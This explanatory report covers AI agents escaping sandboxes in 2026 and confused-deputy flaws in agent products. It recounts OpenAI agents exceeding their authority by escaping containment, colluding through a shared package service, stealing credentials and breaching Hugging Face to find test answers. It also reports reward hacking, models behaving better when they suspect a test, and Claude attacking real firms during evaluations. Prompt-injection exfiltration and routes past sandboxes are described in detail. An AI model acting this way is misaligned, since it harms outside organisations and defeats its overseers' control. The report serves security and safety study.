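According to Faisal, Anthropic concluded that a sandbox boundary alone is not enough and that clear rules "do more than any wall". Siren can't support the claim about rules, because Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and never compared the rules with an intact one. Anthropic also says that the measures do not replace correct configuration and patching, according to 杨. In addition, the scenarios involved an agent doing its owner's work, with no outsider trying to take it over. A rule that a cooperative model follows gives much less protection once a prompt injection gets the model to follow someone else's instructions.

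In principle, the chance that an agent escapes during ordinary work is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that a try succeeds. But multiplying Siren's rates by SandboxEscapeBench's would not give that number, because leaving the sandbox was easy in Siren. A model that takes a password from just outside its sandbox might not spend 12 hours attacking a hypervisor to get one. The two rates could be combined only if the test of willingness required as much effort as a real escape.

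### Models that recognise a test

Siren's results also depend on how models behave when they suspect a test. Anthropic acknowledged that the newer models may have been more cautious because they suspected one, according to *When an agent can escape* (claudenews, 2026). But O'Rahilly told WIRED that other experiments suggest Claude behaves more responsibly when it thinks a situation is real. If so, Siren's results would overstate the problem.

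A small experiment with another new Claude model, Fable 5.2, found the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task on which it could cheat, then added one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent of attempts. The same sentence reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days, used one environment and measured cheating rather than escape, and peralice calls the findings tentative. Still, a model that cheats less when told it is being tested could also have a lower misuse rate in Siren than in real work.

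Anthropic's audits suggest that awareness of being tested is becoming more common among its models. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, investigators found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. The figure was 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company did not report whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

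These doubts apply most to the comparison between old and new models. Mythos 5 misused outside material in a quarter of scenarios even though it might have suspected a test, so its result is still concerning. The newer models' low rates are harder to interpret because they could come from better training, better recognition of tests, or both.

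## What happened when AI agents left their test environments in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to leave their sandboxes, and they were looking for the answers to a test.

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without the classifiers and other safeguards in its products to measure the models' full skill. Two models took part in the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The internal model did most of the damage. The fullest account is OpenAI's own technical report. The company had an obvious interest in how the incident was presented, but it hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike,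 to validate the main findings, and in the report it admits several embarrassing mistakes.

### May and June: a service that the sandboxes shared

Each run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. Agents often need packages, which are ready-made software that programmers download from public registries. OpenAI did not want containers contacting those registries directly, so it ran JFrog's Artifactory, a service that fetched packages from the internet and passed them on. Agents in separate containers could all reach this service and write to it, and many logged in with the same credential.

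On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that required files from Google Drive. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible, but the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to fetch the files through the package service. The attempt failed but left a file in the service. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note there asking other agents to upload it. More agents found notes like this and added their own. They could do this without exploiting anything because the credential that let them download packages also let them write to the service.

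By 26 May, agents had found a flaw in the package service that let them contact outside addresses through it. The service had become a confused deputy, since it used network access that the agents lacked on their behalf. At about the same time, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Green says the team did nothing about it.

Some runs could also read web pages legitimately through a cache that OpenAI controlled. On 26 May, agents discovered they could send data out through it too. They found Hugging Face access tokens that users had accidentally made public, and used them to create a repository and a small relay program on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in.

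On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited another flaw and gained administrator access to the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged network scanning. Staff investigated, correctly traced the scanning to the evaluation, and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call team advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

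It continued until the agents' own traffic made the package service unavailable late on 4 July. While restoring it, responders found an administrator account that no person had created, and took the service offline. They rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the functions that agents had exploited and reported the flaw to JFrog. But the incident-response leaders did not yet appreciate how significant it was that agents in separate runs were working together. The evaluations restarted on 7 July.

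### 8 to 13 July: the break-in

Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service, using a flaw the repair had not fixed. The first outside site they reached was Chromium's public bug tracker. Later that day, they found a new way to leave messages for each other.

On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their containers. One of them tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It then reached the internet through the package service.

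Agents in several runs guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks, perhaps including solutions. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed in a public dataset, and shared them with the others. Using these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software, agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process users' datasets. They took full control of at least one production machine, gained administrator-level access to one connected Kubernetes cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. They gained high-level access in more than one cluster less than 13 hours after running their first command on a single worker.

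Hugging Face's workers opened files uploaded by strangers while holding credentials for production systems, so a malicious file could expose those credentials. Chromium's developers separated image decoders from the password database in 2008 to avoid this kind of exposure.

Some of Hugging Face's limits worked. One GPT-5.6 agent that controlled a worker tried to read the wider cluster's secrets but failed because the worker's credentials did not allow it. Other agents got further with stronger credentials.

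The agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a company that rents out computing power. The application did not require a login. The agents gained full control inside the customer's container and used it as a base for their work on Hugging Face, but Modal told OpenAI that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". This is weaker evidence that isolation holds than the seL4 helicopter test, in which attackers spent six weeks trying to get out, because the agents had little reason to leave a container that already gave them an internet connection.

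### 19 July: OpenAI finds out

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected to the package service. Over the next few hours, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from the cloud service where OpenAI stored them. They also escaped from one of the package service's containers and took control of the machine running it. They did this by adapting a public exploit for a known Linux flaw, which Green says had been public for weeks. In a separate run, agents based on a different internal model regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left where anyone in the environment could read it.

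At 17:34, an agent solved its assigned exercise in the intended way. Responders began stopping the runs three minutes later, five and a half hours after the alert.

The following day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own break-in, so the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

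| Boundary | What it was meant to stop | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Container around each run | Code reaching the machine underneath | No. Two agents got out on 9 July |
| Separation between runs | Agents affecting each other's work | No. The shared service let them exchange messages without exploiting a flaw |
| Outbound network controls | Direct connections to the internet | Yes, against the direct attempt on 9 July |
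| Package service | Uncontrolled access to outside sites | No. Agents got online through it in May, June and July |
| Modal's platform | A customer's code reaching the platform or other customers | Yes, according to Modal |

The network controls worked as OpenAI had designed them to, but this made little difference because they allowed traffic from a service that the agents could manipulate. GPT 5.6-Cyber attacked the hypervisor in Trail of Bits' test, but these agents did not need to, because even a flawless virtual machine would have let them reach the package service.

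### Why did the agents keep trying?

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents were also more likely to join in when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

Training had encouraged this persistence. When OpenAI searched old training records, it found agents that had been rewarded after using methods nobody intended. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and got full credit. In one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents probed their surroundings more as training went on. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that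 every problem has an intended solution.

OpenAI later tested the models with the instructions and tools used in its coding product, Codex. In preliminary experiments, their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell to less than 1 percent of its previous level. As in Anthropic's Siren test, clear instructions had a large effect, though nothing forced the models to follow them.

### The July repairs

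On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and required every run in the affected research environment to use a microVM. At first it gave those runs no outbound network access. It cut off access to the package service and then removed the service from the environment. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

OpenAI then began separating the controls so that one failure would not expose the whole environment. The sandbox and the surrounding cluster now enforce network limits independently, and a compromised program is not supposed to be able to change either set of limits. Staff must pause an activity if they receive a serious alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

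Removing the package service was the most important of these repairs because it closed the route the agents had used repeatedly. The microVMs strengthen a boundary that agents had broken, but breaking it had not been enough to get them online. The 30-minute rule addresses a different failure, which was that staff received a useful alert on 27 June, understood much of what it meant, and let the run continue. OpenAI says its newer monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but better detection alone would not have changed the decision to let the run continue.

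By August, OpenAI was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results on the tasks it tries.

### The September pause

On 20 September, another research model got out of a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Green says the model used the gap to contact an outside chatbot.

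Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown system failed. The model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient.

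The way out was again a supporting service, this time name lookups. Like package downloads, they seem harmless, and many ordinary programs need them. OpenAI had removed one service that could carry messages out, but the sandbox still depended on another.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It announced the pause several days after the pause began, and hours after disclosing another set of incidents. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, agents found and used developer keys for a Department of Education service, but collected only public information. OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

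During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally they would write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described this as a long-term aim because each new level of capability makes a model's behaviour harder to predict.

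In October, OpenAI ended internet access during frontier training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls the replacement an "offline world". The company also had its strongest models attack its containment. They found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. The same boundaries had failed in July, when OpenAI was not looking for failures, so replacing containers with virtual machines had not solved the problem.

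OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out the current rules for three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to customers. A model needs a review before it moves between stages. During research, models train without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A central system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

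Thirty-five seconds is a great improvement on two and a half hours, but it is counted only from when a person or a system gives the order. In September the alert took up to 15 minutes, and in June the staff decided not to give an order.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's announcement in July led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

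Anthropic built and ran the evaluations with an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines had an open internet connection because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. No technical boundary broke, and neither company noticed the connection until the review.

The exercises were "capture the flag" contests, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits.

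- Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, and it obtained several hundred rows of data from a production database.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
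- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The break-ins mostly relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed them.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values or judgement. Claude had been told that everything was simulated and appeared to believe it. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that defence, saying it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Mythos 5 had seen considerable evidence that the internet was real and tended to explain it away. When researchers replayed the episode with stronger hints that the environment was real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on,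 stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The first review also missed an incident, because the AI agents Anthropic used to search the records overlooked some of the runs that had internet access. In one of those runs, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems, bringing the total to four incidents. A wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude examined 9.2 million in more detail, and found no other cases as serious. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, is investigating all four incidents.

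Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. That seems right, but the model can still be criticised, because Claude showed poor judgement in continuing the attacks that an open connection had made possible. In a recreation of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. At either rate, one mistake in the network settings could lead to another attack.

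The misunderstanding also shows why sandboxes need to be tested to confirm that they match their descriptions. Anthropic says that checking every internet path before the evaluations began would have helped reveal the problem. OpenAI's environment had more elaborate controls, so it might have appeared offline in a simple check.

### A new threat or an old mistake?

OpenAI's technical report calls the Hugging Face break-in the first known case of a group of automated agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. It describes the agents' skills as "a critical shift in the security landscape". According to the report, defenders can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs people to direct it or that the attackers' limited attention will slow it down. Agents can try many routes at once, and each agent can build on what the others discover.

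Horatau (2026), a security engineer, considers the Hugging Face incident a failure of ordinary security in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*. He objects that OpenAI took a model trained to find flaws, told it to be persistent, and put it in an environment not designed for hostile code. The containers were separate, but a shared component with internet access connected them. The agents also used one credential, so the package service could not tell them apart. He points out that browser makers assume an attacker will eventually take over a sandbox, and they plan to limit the damage. Thomas Ptacek, another security specialist, also sees the incident as an old kind of segregation failure.

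The early part of the timeline supports them. Agents needed no special skill to leave notes in a place they could all write to. Chrome's developers had solved a similar problem by tying each renderer's requests to one site. OpenAI could have given each run its own credential and a connection that allowed only downloads. It could also have stopped the run on 27 June and patched a Linux flaw that was already public. OpenAI itself says familiar measures such as isolation and strong authentication remain as important as ever.

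But better segregation would have had to withstand more than careless use of a shared folder. The agents found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used commercial product, and when OpenAI repaired one route they soon found another. They then broke into Hugging Face's production systems over a weekend. Hugging Face had made mistakes too, but so have most companies, and few expect an attacker that can look for every mistake at once. Horatau's explanation best accounts for how the agents got out, and OpenAI's for how far they went afterwards.

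Green asks whether sandboxing is enough when separate agents can influence each other, a question that neither side fully answers. Browser sandboxes are based on the idea that taking over one renderer should not help an attacker take over the next. OpenAI's agents passed on credentials and working methods, so a run in a clean container could start with what earlier runs had learned. Green also cites OpenAI research showing that models will spread self-copying prompt injections from one agent to another, though nobody has yet seen this outside experiments.

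Closing the channel between running agents may not remove what they learned in training. OpenAI deleted the first message system when it rebuilt the package service, but the model had already learned from training in that environment while the system was working. On 8 July, research agents that came from that model built a new message system. A browser, by contrast, can discard a hijacked renderer when the user closes the tab, and the next renderer starts without any memory of it.

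## Where do agent products repeat the confused-deputy failure?

Researchers have found confused deputies like OpenAI's package service in agent products that anyone can install. The sandbox often works as intended, but a component outside it acts on something an attacker supplied, as Hardy's compiler did.

### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

When a programmer starts Claude Code in a new folder, it asks whether they trust the folder. The question matters because programmers often open projects that strangers wrote, for instance to review a proposed change, and a project can contain its own settings for Claude Code. These settings can include hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments.

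Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws that let a project trigger actions before the user had agreed. In the simplest case, Anthropic explains, Claude Code read the project's settings as it started, ran a hook from them, and only then asked the user for consent. The confused deputy was Claude Code's start-up code, which had all the user's rights and did not check whether the user had agreed. The AI model was not involved, so better training could not have prevented the attack.

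Public advisories describe several variants. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) covers a bug in the trust prompt that let a project's code run too early. GitLab also lists a related case in which Claude Code checked the version number of the package manager Yarn, and Yarn could load the project's plug-ins before returning it. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*, from the US government's database of software flaws, describes a leak that could happen without running the project's code. The project's settings could change the address to which Claude Code sent its requests, and Claude Code contacted that address before showing the trust prompt, which could expose the user's access key.

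Anthropic fixed each case the same way, by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs a project's configuration. The company advises other developers to treat a newly opened project like a request from the internet, even though the files are already on the user's disk.

The problem came back in March 2026. According to OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026), Claude Code set its permission mode from several settings files, including the project's, before it decided whether to show the trust prompt. A settings file written by a stranger could therefore control whether the prompt appeared. Anthropic fixed this too, but the recurrence suggests how easily a new feature can read a project's files before the trust check.

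The repair also protects users only until they accept the prompt. *TrustFall* (2026), a report by the security company Adversa AI, found that four coding agents then start any MCP servers the project defines, and that these servers run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's prompt used to warn about such servers and let the user decline them, but Adversa says Anthropic removed the warning in version 2.1. The user's agreement doesn't settle whether a boundary has failed, because someone who agrees to open a folder may not realise they are also agreeing to run its programs. Claude Code's users also rarely refused the requests they saw.

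### An approved address and someone else's account

Cowork's virtual machine could send data only to addresses on an approved list. The list had to include the address of Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use Claude, because Cowork can't work without it. Every other Anthropic customer uses the same address.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated a confused-deputy failure in Cowork two days after Anthropic released it in January 2026. A document contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account without asking anyone for approval. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model, but a similar attack worked on Opus 4.5, which resists prompt injection better.

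The deputy was the proxy that checked outgoing traffic. It had authority to send data out of the virtual machine, and it checked the destination but not whose account would receive the data. In cross-site request forgery, the browser attaches the victim's credential to the attacker's request, whereas here the attacker's credential was attached to the victim's files.

Anthropic had known about the weakness for months. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* says Johann Rehberger told Anthropic on 25 October 2025 that the claude.ai chat service had it. Anthropic closed his report within an hour as a model safety issue, which its reward programme for security flaws did not cover. Five days later, it said this was a mistake. Rehberger had proposed that the sandbox let Claude contact only the logged-in user's account.

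Anthropic eventually did much the same. It added a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes API requests only if they carry the token issued for the current session, so even a valid key fails if it isn't that token. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

Anthropic's servers could not have made this check, because a request with the attacker's key looks like any other customer's request. Only the virtual machine can detect that the request came from inside it. But because the proxy runs there too, an agent that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy.

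Anthropic concluded that it had been wrong to treat its list of permitted addresses as places Claude could safely contact. Each entry permits everything that anyone can do at that address. Access to OpenAI's package service was similarly broad, because the service accepted uploads as well as downloads.

### A message from the preview frame

ChatGPT can turn HTML code in a conversation into a small working web page, called a preview. Because the code could be hostile, ChatGPT displays it in a frame with a different web address. The browser's same-origin policy then stops scripts in the frame from reading the signed-in ChatGPT page around it.

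Frames from different origins can still send each other messages through a standard browser function. This is safe if the receiving page checks who sent each message. In October 2026, researchers at the company Parameter found that ChatGPT's main page did not always check (Goyal, 2026, *Do the Math*).

The missing check was in MathLive, a mathematics library that the main page loaded whenever a conversation contained an interactive graph. MathLive accepted messages about its on-screen keyboard from any sender and inserted any HTML they contained into the main page. The researchers used this to run their own script with the authority of the user's signed-in session. The script could read private conversations and change the account, and the victim only had to open a conversation that the attacker had shared.

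The browser kept the preview in its own origin throughout. The attack still worked because the main page, which had access to the account, built something new from the preview's message. The graph and the preview were dangerous only in combination, so a reviewer who examined them separately could easily have missed the connection.

ChatGPT's main page also had a list of sites it was allowed to load scripts from. That list failed much as Cowork's had, because one approved site would return text the researchers had chosen, and the browser ran that text as a script.

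The researchers reported the flaw on 18 October and OpenAI fixed it on 26 October, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026). OpenAI paid them $5,000, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, considers "a bit cheap" for such a serious flaw. Google paid Micky 50 times as much for his Chrome escape.

In November, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported a second flaw in the preview feature. The flaw let specially written content send chat data out even in Lockdown Mode, a stricter ChatGPT setting. OpenAI has fixed this flaw too.

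### Files that other programs run later

In July 2026 the security company Pillar published seven reports on sandbox escapes in the coding agents Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) summarises their findings. In almost every case, the agent wrote a file where it was allowed to write, and a program outside the sandbox later acted on that file with the user's full rights, so the agent did not have to break the sandbox itself.

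Four of the seven findings are straightforward to fix. The version numbers come partly from Miner's *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (2026).

| Product | Deputy outside the sandbox | What it failed to check | Repaired in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The part that runs hooks when the agent finishes a turn | Whether the agent had written the hook | 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The extension that runs Git | Whether the agent had created the Git settings it used | 3.0.0 |
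| Cursor | The extension that looks for copies of Python | Whether the agent had altered the copy it started | 3.1.2 |
| Codex CLI | The rule that lets certain commands skip approval | What an approved Git command's options would make it do | 0.95.0 |

The Git case in Cursor shows why it is hard to protect files by name. Cursor's sandbox already stopped agents from changing settings in the usual Git folder, but Git also accepts a folder with a different name. In the hook case, Cursor read a settings file designed for Claude Code. Miner points out that as products adopt each other's file formats, the list of files that can start a program grows and nobody is responsible for all of it.

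OSV's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) describes a similar flaw in Claude Code. An attacker could make it misidentify Git's folder, so that a Git operation outside the sandbox changed files in the user's home directory. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163.

A fifth Pillar finding concerned Docker's background service, which starts containers and has far more access to the computer than a sandboxed agent. An agent able to contact the service could use it to do things the sandbox blocked. Miner reports that Cursor fixed its exposure, while OpenAI classed the report as informational and the Gemini CLI team pointed to its documentation.

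Google accepted the remaining two reports, both about Antigravity, but lowered their priority because an attacker would have to trick the user or get them to trust a malicious project. Pillar lists no fix for either. These attacks do need more preparation than a web page that infects every visitor, but programmers open unfamiliar projects all the time, and the sandbox is there partly to protect them from hostile ones.

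Java's rule of checking every caller would not have caught these attacks. By the time the editor runs the file, the agent may have finished and no longer be one of the callers. The program that reads the file would need a record of who wrote it, but an ordinary file system records only the user account, which the agent and its owner often share.

Cohen and colleagues therefore want products to record whether a person, the original project or an agent wrote each file. They also recommend asking the user before an agent changes anything that runs automatically, and running helper programs under the same limits as the agent. The last recommendation seems the strongest, because it does not depend on a complete list of dangerous files. It would be inconvenient, though, because a program such as Git may need the user's password to send finished work to a server.

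Pillar, which sells software that monitors these handoffs, draws a stronger conclusion than its evidence supports. Cohen and colleagues write that an agent that can write other systems' future inputs "was never sandboxed in the first place". A sandbox still limits what an agent can do directly, and an attacker must find a program outside the sandbox that will act on the agent's files. Vendors have fixed several of those programs.

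### Commands on the safe list

Many coding agents have a list of commands that can run without the user's approval, usually because they only display information. Codex's list included `git show`, which normally displays an earlier version of a file or a change. With certain options it can also write files, and Pillar found that an agent could use this to affect what Git did next. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid a reward for a high-severity bug.

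A command's effect can also change without any unusual options. In *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) discuss a January 2026 flaw in Cursor that let an earlier step alter the environment, a set of values that programs read when they start, and so make an approved command do something harmful. Snowflake's *CVE-2026-6442* describes a now-fixed flaw in the company's Cortex Code agent, which validated commands incorrectly and let some of them run outside the sandbox.

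These lists classify a command by its name, which doesn't reliably indicate what the command will do. Chrome once had a similar flaw, because its browser process accepted the site identity that a renderer supplied for itself.

Chrome's engineers could switch to the browser process's own record. A program that checks commands has no equivalent, because a command's effect depends on its options, the current folder, the settings files and the environment as well as its name, and the agent can influence all of these. A checker could examine more of them, but it would still be predicting what another program will do.

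The operating system's kernel can refuse an action when a command tries to open a file or a network connection, whatever the command's name is, so it doesn't have to predict what the command will do. A list of approved commands is therefore a reasonable way to decide which ones can skip a prompt, as long as the sandbox still applies to all of them. The list becomes dangerous when being on it also lets a command run outside the sandbox.

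### When the request comes from the right person

Most of these flaws arose because a program did not establish who had supplied a file, a message or an access key. Knowing the source would not have helped in an internal exercise that Anthropic ran in February 2026.

A researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step told Claude to collect the employee's cloud access keys and send them to an outside address. The employee pasted it in. When Anthropic tried the same prompt 25 times, Claude sent the keys 24 times.

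The 95 percent confidence interval for that result is about 80 to nearly 100 percent. The result applies only to this one prompt, which was written to be convincing, and not to such attacks in general. Still, the success rate is far above those in Gray Swan's prompt injection test.

Claude was the deputy, with the employee's authority to read the keys and use the network. Anthropic's defences in the model depend on distinguishing what the user wants from instructions in other people's text. Here the user had entered the instruction themselves, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

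Asking the employee for permission would not have helped much, because the attacker had already persuaded them to run the whole prompt. The trust prompt would not have helped either, since the harmful text was not in the project folder.

The remaining defense is to limit what the agent's code can reach, which works without anyone judging whether the request is honest. If the sandbox hides the files that contain the keys, Claude can't read or send them. If the network rules block the outside address, Claude can't send the keys there even after reading them.

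These limits have to be in place beforehand. Claude Code's default settings fall short because they leave the key files readable and let the user, who in this case had been fooled, allow a new network address when asked. A company that wants to stop this attack reliably has to set limits that its employees can't lift on request. The Cowork leak showed that the addresses already allowed also have to be safe, because an attacker could choose one of them.

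Anthropic's staff discovered another risk when they discussed the exercise. Someone posted the working prompt in the company's internal chat, and a colleague pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read that chat. The team added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### Do custom-built parts fail first?

Anthropic drew a general lesson from its incidents in May 2026 and advises other developers to be wary of custom components. The hypervisors, system-call filters and container software it used had survived years of attacks, and they held in its products as well. The failures were in the components it had built around them, such as the Cowork proxy.

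A report from July appears to support this. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) describes how researchers at the security company Armadin could gain full control inside Cowork's virtual machine on Windows and remove its network limits. They exploited a weakness in Anthropic's service for managing the virtual machine and did not break the hypervisor. Anthropic does not regard this as a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the user's computer. That is a fair objection, since such an attacker can usually read the user's files anyway. But Cowork's virtual machine is hidden from most security software, so an attacker could use it to work unnoticed.

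Another July report is harder to reconcile with the lesson. Researchers at Accomplish AI connected one folder to Cowork on a Mac, and the agent then read and wrote files far outside it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, a flaw in the Linux kernel inside the virtual machine let an ordinary user there gain full control. The virtual machine also had a writable connection to the Mac's whole file system, which only a user with full control was supposed to reach. In May, Anthropic had written that only the user's chosen folder and Claude's settings folder on the host were visible.

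The failure involved the Linux kernel, which is standard and heavily attacked software, as well as custom work. The kernel's developers had fixed the flaw in mid-June, according to Techzine, about five weeks before Accomplish AI published its findings. But the kernel flaw alone would have given the agent control of only the virtual machine. The agent reached the Mac because the product was designed to connect the Mac's entire disk to the virtual machine.

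Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 people had been exposed. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without directly fixing the local version, although its next release ran Cowork in the cloud by default. Legouge (2026) reports in *Cowork, l'agent de Claude quitte votre PC* that since 6 October, new Cowork tasks for Pro and Max subscribers run only on Anthropic's servers. Tasks already started on users' own computers can continue there. For new tasks, the change removes the route to the user's disk, but the work no longer stays on the user's machine.

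Tests of virtual machines provide the clearest evidence against Anthropic's generalisation. Trail of Bits' agent escaped through flaws in QEMU and KVM, which are widely used and long studied, and OpenAI's strongest models found ways out of hardened virtual machines. None of these attacks required a mistake in either company's custom code.

Anthropic's incidents also can't show that the standard parts were sound. An attacker who finds an easy way through a proxy has no reason to spend 12 hours on the hypervisor behind it. The hypervisor is then recorded as having held, even though the attacker never tested it. The lesson is useful for deciding where to look first, but it is weak evidence about what would happen after a company repaired its own code.

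MathLive, Git and Docker each served as a deputy in one of these attacks, and all three are standard software with many users, so "custom" may not be quite the right category either. Git's developers could reasonably assume that the owner of a project had chosen its settings, and MathLive's listener accepted keyboard messages as if no hostile page could send them. The problems began when agent products put these tools next to code that strangers could influence. The developers of gVisor and KVM, however, expected hostile input from the start. KVM still had flaws, but attackers had to find an error in it, whereas they could exploit Git's normal behavior.

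## Can capability designs work for AI agents?

Most of the deputies in agent products failed because they had no way to identify whose request they were carrying out. Hardy's remedy was to tie the authority to the request. The simplest version for agents, which companies already offer, keeps access keys out of the sandbox. More ambitious designs track where each piece of an agent's data came from before letting the agent act on it, but most of the evidence about these designs comes from research prototypes.

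### Keys that stay outside the sandbox

In Deno's sandbox, the agent's code holds only a placeholder for a key, and a proxy outside the sandbox swaps in the real key when a request goes to an approved host. Deno points out that an attacker who gets the agent to send the placeholder to another site gains nothing. Willison built a similar mechanism into the external sandboxes he released in November 2026.

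The placeholder works much like the forwarding program that Redell described in 1974. The agent makes its requests through an intermediary that the owner can turn off. Someone who copies everything in the sandbox still can't use the account from another computer.

Some keys may have to stay inside the agent's environment. OpenAI recommends keeping keys for outside services with a broker that adds them to approved requests. But the program that connects that environment to OpenAI also needs a key, which the agent's code can read. OpenAI limits the damage by making that key usable only for connecting environments.

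A placeholder protects the key but not the account. If the key can read, send and delete mail, a prompt injection may be able to do all three, because the key's permissions are still ambient authority inside the sandbox.

CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, describes an Australian case from August in which an agent booking a gym class cancelled a stranger's reservation, although nobody had asked it to. The gym's booking service did not check who owned a reservation, so the agent could do this with the access its owner had given it, without leaving a sandbox or stealing a key.

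CoSAI recommends permissions that name the resource as well as the service, which would let the agent cancel only its owner's reservations. The gym's own server is the best place to enforce this. A proxy could do it too, but it would have to interpret each request to each service, which is much harder than checking a host name.

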